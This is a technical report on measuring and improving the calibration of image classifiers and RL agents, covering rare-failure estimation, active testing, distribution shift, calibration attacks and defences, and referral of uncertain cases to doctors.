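| Find one failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
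| Estimate the failure rate, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. Finding a failure takes just one bad starting condition, whereas a good estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing. If the predictor's output f(x) is much too low for one of them, the tests will rarely include it and the estimate will usually be too low.

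Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor tends to err in the safer direction because it learned from weaker agents. They also suggest running random tests alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The approach fails if the finished agent has kinds of failure that earlier versions did not. A similar method for classifiers could learn from the confident errors of earlier training stages, but this study did not include one.

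The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. The learned predictor led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to a failure and reaches zero when the failure occurs. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, and L₀ set to minus infinity,

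P(s(X) ≥ 0) = Πₖ P(s(X) ≥ Lₖ | s(X) ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a version that sets the levels as it goes.

1. Draw a large number of random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that the top 10% of inputs reach it, but never above zero. Record the share that reach it.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are as many as before.
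4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

If four levels each keep 10% of the inputs and 40% of the last set reach zero, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.4 = 0.00004.

One test of multilevel splitting used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier work had checked 500 properties of the network exactly and found that 172 of them have at least one violating input. Multilevel splitting found a violation for each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Random sampling took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples. Neither method reported a violation of any of the other 328 properties.

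A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because it comes with actual examples. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are none, since the algorithm stops and reports zero when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, and rarer failures may still exist.

The score could be adapted to calibration, for instance by measuring how close the confidence on a noise image is to 0.95. The method would then estimate how common overconfident noise is, although Webb and colleagues studied changes in the predicted class. A computer must evaluate the score millions of times, so the method doesn't suit failures that only a doctor's label can reveal. The score must also measure how close an input is to failing. Uesato and colleagues avoided classical methods of this kind because their agents' results were only success or failure.

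*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites driving research that also used splitting, to estimate how often driving policies fail. It notes that splitting handles many input dimensions better than methods that need an explicit formula for the search distribution.

### Active testing

When labels are the main cost, active testing can estimate average performance from fewer of them. It suits the doctor with thousands of scans and time to check fifty. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, pick inputs at random but give higher probability to those that are likely to have a large loss, such as a wrong prediction. They then average the losses with weights:

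estimate = (1/M) Σₘ vₘ · lossₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1)

Here N is the number of inputs in the pool, M is the number of labels, and qₘ is the probability of picking the m-th input from those still unlabelled. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be picked, every weight is 1. For the first of 50 picks from a pool of 2,000, an input with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.51, and one with half the uniform probability gets 1.98. The weighted estimate is unbiased. The unweighted estimate of the error was clearly too high, because the method picked difficult inputs more often.

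Active testing needs a model, called a surrogate, to predict which inputs have a large loss. Using the classifier itself as the surrogate works badly for overconfident mistakes, because it assigns them a low probability of error. For a network trained on only 250 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes, this choice did worse than random sampling. An ensemble of separately trained networks did much better, since its members often disagreed with the classifier's confident mistakes. With ensembles, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. These comparisons leave out the computation needed to train the ensemble. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that research on active testing typically ignores every cost except labelling.

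The weights work for any average over inputs, including the Brier score and the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in a region chosen beforehand. The weights don't remove the ECE's upward bias in small samples, because the ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin.

Adversarial distance could supply the sampling probabilities. The search by Bennette and colleagues labels the most fragile predictions first, so its labels can't be weighted by sampling probability. If it drew predictions at random, favoring fragile ones but giving every prediction some chance, the same labels could be used to find confident errors and estimate overall accuracy. Whether this would reduce the number of labels needed depends on how well fragility predicts errors.

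### When the distribution changes

A held-out estimate is no longer well supported when the classifier is used on data from a different distribution. Suppose the rare region makes up 0.1% of scans at one hospital but 10% at another. Its possible contribution to the ECE rises from 0.0004 to 0.04, and nobody could have predicted this from an average over the first hospital's scans. The measurement of the region may still be useful. If accuracy there is 0.5 at both hospitals, someone can calculate the number of extra errors at the second by counting how many of its scans fall in the region.

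In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on 80 distorted versions of each test set, using 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the distorted versions.

| Dataset | Method | A quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
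| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling fitted to undistorted images still helped, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortions got stronger, and ensembles degraded less. On online advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

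Newer classifiers can become better calibrated under distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same classes, Hekler and colleagues found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of three older architectures rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of three newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence but doesn't guarantee that they will be well calibrated on another distribution.

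Distortions may also be a poor guide to natural changes such as a new scanner or a different population. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on the original distribution, so the method with the best held-out ECE may be the wrong choice for a new site.

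Two recent tests show that temperature scaling fitted to one kind of data may not improve calibration on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 for a geospatial model on images with cloud added, and 0.403 after a correction fitted to clear images. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect two conditions in chest X-rays from one hospital system, then tested them on X-rays from another. Across the four combinations of network and condition, the correction changed the ECE by at most 0.006, in no consistent direction.

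Zhang and colleagues put more emphasis on the rise in confidence in wrong predictions, which occurred in all four combinations (in one, from 0.721 to 0.764). But all their fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. The increase was therefore certain in advance, and we can learn little about the shift from it. The temperatures were also fitted on only 202 images.

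Importance weighting can sometimes adapt a held-out estimate to a new distribution. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states three conditions for this: the probability of each label given the input must be the same at both sites, every kind of input at the new site must also occur at the old one, and the weights must be correct. In the hospital example, each old scan from the region gets a weight of 0.10/0.001 = 100, and each of the others gets about 0.90. The weighted estimate is unbiased but noisy. The standard effective sample size formula, (Σw)²/Σw², shows that the 5,000 labelled scans are equivalent to only about 460 equally weighted ones, and all the information about the region still comes from five scans.

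Unlabelled inputs from the new site can help to estimate the weights, but they can't show whether the first condition holds. Suppose two new sites have identical inputs, but the classifier's accuracy is 75% at one and 25% at the other. Any correction based only on unlabelled inputs must give the same mean confidence at both sites, so that mean differs from the accuracy by 25 percentage points or more for at least one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove a general result of this kind, with the same minimum error.

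A few labels from the new site may therefore be more useful than many from the old one. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct, and applied corrections fitted on one kind of task to another, across eight kinds. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for Platt scaling (a two-parameter correction) fitted on the old task. The two results differ in method as well as in the source of the labels, and each test used only 24 items, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

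They also tested whether a change in accuracy between tasks could serve as a warning. The warning was weak because accuracy can fall without harming calibration if confidence falls with it. A formal test based on the change detected a failed transfer only 13% of the time, even with 1,024 labels.

### Whether searched inputs are realistic

A common objection to adversarial search is that the inputs it finds would never occur in practice. This objection is strong for the earlier linear classifier. If noise moved each of the 3,072 input values up or down at random by the same amount, the chance of producing exactly the perturbation that the search found would be 1 in 2^3072, so the failure is irrelevant if the classifier is exposed only to accidental noise.

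The objection doesn't apply to every search. Bennette and colleagues label real images from a pool, and Uesato and colleagues allow only starting conditions that the agent's ordinary environment can produce. Uesato and colleagues also note that many researchers have questioned the practical value of studying small image perturbations. A simulator makes it easier to move beyond these perturbations because it detects crashes automatically, so nobody has to label the inputs.

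When a classifier has hostile users, the past frequency of failures is a poor predictor of future failures. Someone who wants a forged document to pass a check can search for one input that works and submit it a thousand times. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, saying that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. A held-out ECE gives no guarantee here either, because the attacker chooses the input distribution.

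The weight this reply deserves depends on who can alter the inputs and what they would gain. A public website that accepts uploaded images is much more exposed than a hospital scanner that sends its images straight to the classifier. An attacker has no reason to stay within a perturbation budget chosen by researchers, so a classifier that withstands every perturbation within it may still fail on a larger one.

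### Choosing a method for the question

| Question | Method | Main requirement or limit |
|---|---|---|
| How well does confidence match accuracy on average? | ECE or another held-out measure | Random labelled inputs from the distribution of interest |
| Does a confident error exist? | Search of a pool or around known inputs | A true label, or a good reason to assume one |
| Is a suspected region miscalibrated? | Fresh labels from the region | A rule fixed before labelling |
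| How often does the region occur? | Count of its members in logged inputs | A log that represents current use |
| How often does a rare yes-or-no failure occur? | Importance weighting with a learned predictor (Uesato and colleagues) | Earlier failures that resemble the current ones |
| How often does a failure with a graded score occur? | Multilevel splitting (Webb and colleagues) | A score that a computer can evaluate cheaply |
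| What is the accuracy or Brier score, given few labels? | Active testing (Kossen and colleagues) | Known selection probabilities and a good surrogate |
| Is the classifier calibrated at a new site? | Labels from that site | Weighted old labels work only under the conditions above |
| Can a hostile user change the confidence? | Calibration attack | An unsuccessful attack proves little |
| How far could any perturbation within a budget move it? | Certificate | Often a loose bound, and only for that budget |

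## Training and correcting classifiers with the inputs found

Someone who has found inputs with unreliable confidence can retrain the classifier or change how people use its predictions. Most of the retraining methods below perturb images during training, in the hope of also making confidence more reliable on unperturbed images. That hope is more reasonable if the classifier was already miscalibrated on the images whose predictions are easiest to change by perturbation.

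### Are fragile images miscalibrated?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared calibration with adversarial robustness in classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that changed the predicted class. They sorted the images by this length, split them into ten equal groups, and measured accuracy, confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) on the original images in each group.

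Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on all three datasets. The most fragile images generally had the largest ECE, and the most robust images had an ECE close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most fragile group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

Both the trend and the exception have a simpler explanation. Suppose a linear two-class classifier's log-odds are always twice what they should be. An image's distance from the class boundary is proportional to its log-odds, so fragile images are just the ones with low confidence.

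| True probability that the prediction is correct | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.088 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.010 |

Calibration error is largest for fairly fragile images and almost zero for both robust images and the most fragile ones. But fragility gives no information here beyond the confidence itself, and a temperature of 2 would correct the confidence of every prediction. Bennette and colleagues separated the effects of fragility and confidence by comparing each image with others of the same confidence. Qin and colleagues did not, so their results show that fragile images are often miscalibrated, but not that fragility is the reason.

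### Label smoothing by fragility

Qin and colleagues used the grouping to change how a network learns. A training label normally gives probability 1 to the correct class. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to the other classes, which discourages very high confidence. With K classes and smoothing strength ε, the label becomes

smoothed label = (1 − ε) · original label + ε/K

Their method learns a separate ε for each of ten fragility groups.

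1. Sort the training images and a separate validation set by fragility, and split each into ten groups.
2. Start with ordinary labels, so the correct class has a label value of 1 in every group.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure confidence and accuracy in each validation group.
4. Lower the correct class's label value in the matching training group by α · (confidence − accuracy), where α sets the size of the step. Keep the value above 1/K and no higher than 1.
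5. Work out ε from the new label value v, using ε = (1 − v) · K/(K − 1), and continue training.

For example, if a validation group has confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, and α is 0.1, the label value falls from 1 to 0.99. With ten classes, each of the other nine then gets about 0.0011.

A network can fit its training data so closely that its confidence is near 100% on every training image, so sorting these images by confidence would not work. Their fragility still differs, which makes it useful here even if, on test images, fragility mostly reflects confidence.

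The table gives the ECE in per cent. The results on corrupted images come from different networks, for which the researchers ranked fragility by attacking an ordinary network once, before training. For the first two columns, they repeated the attacks during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
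| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing, one fixed strength | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Label smoothing, one learned strength | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Label smoothing by fragility | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Comparing one learned strength with ten is the best test of whether fragility helps, since the two methods are otherwise the same. Grouping halves the error on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by only 0.38 points on CIFAR-100, not much more than the variation between training runs. The clearest benefit is on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the error falls from 9.6% to 6.4% even though the network never trained on corrupted images.

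The ranking that needs less computation is less convincing on CIFAR-100. On corrupted images from that dataset, it gave an ECE of 14.2%, about the same as temperature scaling (14.0%). Repeating the attacks during training lowered the ECE to 13.2%. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, Mixup had the lowest ECE, at 1.69%, although it trains on blends of two images and doesn't measure fragility.

An ensemble of five networks that had each learned their own smoothing had an ECE of 5.1% on corrupted ImageNet images, worse than an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Averaging the networks' predictions tends to lower confidence, so smoothing each network separately may correct for overconfidence twice. When the researchers set the smoothing from the confidence of the whole ensemble, the ECE fell to 4.0%.

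The method also can't do much for a network that is underconfident from the start, because step 4 would have to raise a label value that already begins at its maximum of 1. This limits its use for the newer architectures that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident.

### Training on calibration adversaries

Label smoothing by fragility uses attacks only to sort images. Emde and colleagues instead train on the perturbed images themselves, in a method they call adversarial calibration training. For network parameters θ, it solves

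minimise over θ: L(f_θ(xₙ + γₙ*), yₙ), where γ* = the perturbations within the budget that maximise calibration loss

L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label. Each training step first searches for perturbations that make calibration as bad as possible, then adjusts the network to give the true labels more probability on the resulting images. The calibration loss guides the search, but the weight updates do not minimise it directly.

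One version of the method searches for the highest Brier score, and the other uses the solver from the researchers' certification method to search for the highest ECE. Because the ECE depends on which predictions fall in the same bin, the ECE version must perturb a whole batch together, and the researchers increased the batch size from 256 to 2,048. This version took only about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training.

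The training started from smoothed networks that had already been adversarially trained, and ran for ten more passes through the data. The table gives the approximate certified calibration error, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 for the best-calibrated networks with similar certified accuracy at each radius.

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting networks | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
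| More ordinary adversarial training | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 |
| Brier score adversaries | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 |
| ECE adversaries | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |

Half of the fall from 56.36% to 47.08% at radius 1.00 also occurs with further ordinary adversarial training, as does most of the improvement at the smaller radii. The advantage of ECE adversaries is therefore about 4.6 points at the largest radius and close to zero elsewhere.

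The certified Brier score supports a real benefit at that radius. Training with ECE adversaries lowers it from 0.363 to 0.249, while further ordinary training lowers it to 0.319. The square root of this score is a guaranteed upper limit on the ECE, so the limit falls from 0.60 to 0.50 with ECE adversaries and to 0.56 with further ordinary training. A limit of 0.50 is still far too high to make the confidence trustworthy under attack.

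One of the starting networks, which used more noise, already had a certified calibration error of 46.71% at radius 1.00, but its certified accuracy was only 30.4%. Training with ECE adversaries reached about the same error with a certified accuracy of at least 35%.

At radius 1.00, training with ECE adversaries also lowered the error from 60.18% to 49.68% on SVHN and from 60.46% to 53.11% on CIFAR-100. These comparisons do not include a model given more ordinary training, so part of the improvement may again come from the extra training passes. Each also uses only 500 test images, and on CIFAR-100 fewer than a fifth of those had a correct, certified prediction at this radius.

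On ImageNet, the error fell only from 66.09% to 64.99%. Adding the calibration error to the training loss lowered it slightly further, to 64.23%. Emde and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train directly for calibration also had trouble on ImageNet or left it out.

### A calibration adversary for image segmentation

A more recent method trains separate networks, called attackers, to find the difficult images. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) applied this method to SAM2, a large network that outlines an object after a user marks a few points on it. SAM2 gives one confidence score for the whole outline, so a user can't tell which parts are doubtful. The researchers added a component that estimates uncertainty for each pixel and trained it against two attackers.

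The first attacker changes the colours and contrast of individual objects. The second bends the image slightly, mainly near the edges of objects, and bends the correct outline in the same way. The label therefore still fits the altered image, and the method does not rely on the perturbation leaving the label unchanged.

Part of the attackers' objective concerns calibration. If e is the error at a pixel and u its uncertainty, both between 0 and 1, this part is proportional to

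e · exp(−u) + (1 − e) · exp(u)

The attackers try to increase this value, which they can do by lowering the uncertainty where the prediction is wrong and raising it where the prediction is right. However, a confident error and a confident correct prediction both score 1, while an uncertain correct prediction scores 2.72. The reward for causing errors therefore has to come from the ordinary segmentation loss, which the attackers also try to increase. The segmentation network is trained with that loss on original and altered images, much as in adversarial calibration training.

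Zhou and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on 23 others, including street scenes, aerial images and photographs of rubbish. They mainly measured how often the prediction for a patch of the image was either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Uncertainty values chosen at random would score about 50%. Training with the attackers raised the average from 55.4% to 63.7%, and raised segmentation quality from 79.9 to 81.6 on a 100-point scale. The ECE improved much less, from 0.123 to 0.117.

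Standard adversarial perturbations did worse than no perturbations, with a score of 52.9% and an ECE of 0.130. This suggests that the choice of adversary matters, but the two methods differ in both the kind of change they make and their goal, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

The method that improved results on new data lowered the score on the dataset used for training from 86.9% to 81.6%. The network was also underconfident on some new datasets, where it was uncertain even when it was right. The researchers consider this caution desirable where safety matters.

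### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested two of their own defences against the maximum miscalibration attack, which raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones. The first is adversarial training on images perturbed by their white-box calibration attacks. The second, compression scaling, raises low confidence values after the prediction, without changing the network.

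Compression scaling divides the range of confidence into equal bins and assigns each bin b to a narrower bin b′ at a higher level. A confidence z then becomes

new confidence = min(b′) + (z − min(b)) · width(b′)/width(b)

For instance, if the bin from 0.2 to 0.4 maps to the range from 0.80 to 0.84, a confidence of 0.30 becomes 0.82. The method produces the new value by finding a separate temperature for each input, which doesn't change the predicted class. The reasoning is that accurate classifiers should usually be confident, so low confidence is often a sign of an attack.

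The results for a ResNet-50 were as follows. The first three columns are for CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack | After attack, Caltech-101 | After attack, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
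| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling helped before the attack but hardly at all after it. On every dataset, training on calibration attacks protected the network less than ordinary adversarial training did, although it reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-100. A likely cause of the lower protection is that the white-box attack is weaker than the black-box one, so the training images were much milder than those the network was later tested on.

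Compression scaling has the lowest ECE after the attack, but ECE is a poor way to judge it. A classifier with 88% accuracy that gave every image a confidence of 0.88 would keep an ECE of zero under any attack that preserved its predictions, but its confidence would not help separate correct predictions from errors. Compression scaling moves some way towards this extreme. If the new bins keep the order of the old ones, errors that an attacker pushed to the top of the confidence ranking stay there.

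The method's assumption also fails when a classifier is often wrong. Confidence may be low because an image is unfamiliar or ambiguous, and raising it then hides a useful warning.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training in 2020. As Obadinma and colleagues describe it, the method trains a network to give adversarial images low confidence so that a filter can reject them. In this report's terms, the network is deliberately made underconfident on perturbed images whose class is still obvious, so that low confidence can serve as a warning that something is wrong.

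The method doesn't necessarily make confidence more reliable on ordinary images. When Qin and colleagues trained networks with it, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.49% from ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the error was higher, at 7.95% compared with 6.11%.

### Underconfidence after adversarial training

The evidence on whether adversarial training improves calibration seems to conflict. Emde and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues as showing that robust models are better calibrated. But Emde and colleagues' own adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated on ordinary images than the standard ones.

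The title of the 2022 paper *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* suggests how both results could be true. Lowering a network's confidence improves calibration only until confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a standard network has accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.90, a gap of 0.10. Two adversarially trained versions with accuracy 0.70 could both be less overconfident than the standard network, but one with confidence 0.65 would have a smaller gap of 0.05, while one with confidence 0.50 would have a larger gap of 0.20.

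The networks that Emde and colleagues trained seem to have become underconfident, because the attack that raised their confidence also reduced their calibration error. A short calculation gives the minimum amount of underconfidence. Let U be the part of the calibration error that comes from underconfident bins, and O the part from overconfident ones.

1. The calibration error is U + O, and mean confidence minus accuracy is O − U. The error is therefore (mean confidence − accuracy) + 2U.
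2. The attack raises mean confidence and leaves accuracy alone, so mean confidence minus accuracy can only grow.
3. The calibration error after the attack is at least as large as this new difference.
4. The old error is therefore at most the new error plus 2U, which means that U is at least half the fall in the error.

On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 20.69% to 11.92%, so U is at least 4.4 points. On ImageNet, it fell from 9.03% to 0.91%, so U is at least 4.1 points. The true value of U exceeds each of these bounds by half the amount the attack added to mean confidence. Underconfidence accounts for a substantial part of the error in both networks, and probably most of it on ImageNet.

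The robust networks that Obadinma and colleagues took from a public leaderboard had a similar problem. Their ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was between 0.137 and 0.190. A cumulative measure of consistent overconfidence or underconfidence gave almost the same values, so nearly all the error was in one direction, though these figures don't show which. The researchers judged the networks unsuitable for uses that depend on calibration.

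A temperature below 1, fitted on held-out data, could remove much of this underconfidence without changing any predictions, but it would also remove some of the protection. Suppose a two-class network has confidence 0.70 and an attack can lower its log-odds by 0.4, which reduces confidence to 0.61. With a temperature of 0.5, the same attack reduces confidence from 0.85 to 0.71, a drop of about 14 points instead of 9. An adversarially trained network's confidence may therefore be stable partly because it is low.

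### When the trade is worthwhile

On ImageNet, adversarial training has the lower average calibration error only when attackers perturb more than about 14% of images. We calculated this average from the earlier results for ordinary images and for the worst attack, weighted by how common each is.

On CIFAR-10, the standard network does better even if attackers perturb every image. These comparisons leave out the main purpose of adversarial training, which is to stop attackers from changing the predicted class. They also use the networks as trained, and fitting a temperature to each could change the result.

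Emde and colleagues found a related trade-off among their smoothed networks. At small radii, networks with high certified accuracy tended to have low certified calibration error, but at large radii they tended to have high calibration error. The researchers suggest that certifying a prediction at a large radius requires a wide margin over the runner-up class, which can encourage overconfidence, but they did not test this.

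Another possible cause is that the error covers only certified predictions, so a network that certifies more predictions may be including harder images with wider confidence intervals.

### Lowering confidence in a confirmed region

Retraining is often unnecessary when new labels have confirmed a failure in a region that can be identified with a simple rule. The easiest correction is to replace the classifier's confidence in that region with the accuracy measured there. This doesn't affect inputs outside the region, and an analyst can undo it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's local correction applies the same idea to regions learned from data.

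The earlier region, which makes up 0.1% of inputs, has confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.41. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 would reduce the score to 0.25. An analyst who instead sets the confidence to an accuracy estimated from the labels of 20 random inputs in the region will usually miss the exact value, but the score will still average about 0.26.

More generally, let a be the accuracy in the region, g the gap between confidence and accuracy, and n the number of labels. Leaving the confidence alone adds g² to the best possible Brier score. Replacing it with the estimated accuracy adds a(1 − a)/n on average. The correction is therefore worthwhile, on average, when

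n > a(1 − a)/g²

When confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4, two labels are enough for a correction. If accuracy were 0.85 and the gap only 0.05, the correction would need more than 51 labels, and using fewer could easily widen the gap.

A corrected confidence may be too low to use as a class probability. In a two-class problem, an accuracy of 0.3 means the other class is more likely, so the analyst should consider reversing the prediction. With more classes, the system can report the chance of being correct separately from the class probabilities.

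### Abstaining and referring cases to a person

Lowering the confidence matters most when it changes what happens next. Emde and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that uses confidence to decide whether a doctor should look at a case. If an error costs C and a doctor's check costs R, and the doctor is always right, referral pays when

(1 − probability of being correct) · C > R

If an error costs five times as much as a check, the system should refer a case for checking when the classification has a probability below 0.8 of being correct. Correcting the confidence in the rare region from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore causes the system to refer cases there that it would otherwise have accepted.

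Out of a million cases, the rule sends about 1,000 to a doctor and catches about 500 errors. Preventing those errors is worth 2,500 checks. If 20% of all other cases have confidence 0.9 and are calibrated, raising the threshold to include them would send the doctor about 201,000 cases and catch about 20,500 errors. Preventing those errors is worth about 102,500 checks, so the doctor would do almost twice as many checks as the errors justify.

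When no person is available, the system can abstain. This makes sense if no answer is better than a wrong one, but someone should record how often it abstains and for which patients. The inputs in a region may come largely from one group of patients, who would then lose access to the system.

In a small test, Zhou and colleagues automatically removed uncertain fragments from the outlines that their segmentation network produced. This improved the outlines on 17 of the 23 datasets, although the average gain was only 0.09 points. With the network trained without attackers, the same step made the outlines worse on 14 datasets. Discarding uncertain predictions can therefore make results worse if the uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

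Referral by confidence also gives an attacker a new target. An underconfidence attack like the one by Obadinma and colleagues would send a doctor too many cases to review. Their overconfidence attack raised a ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 0.996. At that average, no more than 2% of predictions can have confidence below 0.8. About 12% are wrong, so if only cases below 0.8 were referred, most of the errors would escape review. Emde and colleagues add that an attacker who visibly damages calibration might force the operator to take the system out of service.

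Sending suspicious images to a person only partly solves the problem, because calibration attacks are harder to detect than attacks that change the label. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100. The best one ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one 99.8% of the time for the standard black-box attack, but 89.4% of the time for the maximum miscalibration version. Another detector's rate fell from 90.1% to 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

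A person reviewing a case may also rely too much on the classifier. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on high-confidence predictions, and in which a few confident mistakes damaged trust and performance. For cases from a region where the classifier is known to be overconfident, the reviewer should therefore see the corrected value or make a judgement before seeing any prediction.

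### Collecting more labels

Labels from the region can also help train a better classifier if the errors come from gaps in the training data, such as the lack of black cats in the Kaggle13 training images. More labels won't help if the input lacks the information needed to decide. For example, when two conditions look identical on a scan, training on more scans can't raise accuracy on those cases above the percentage that have the more common condition. The right response is then to lower the classifier's confidence or use a different medical test.

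The analyst can use the rule that defines a confirmed region to select examples from the log, as in the confirmation test, and should hold some of them back from training. Retraining changes the classifier's confidence, so any earlier correction for the region needs replacing, and the new correction can be estimated only from examples that the retrained classifier has not trained on.
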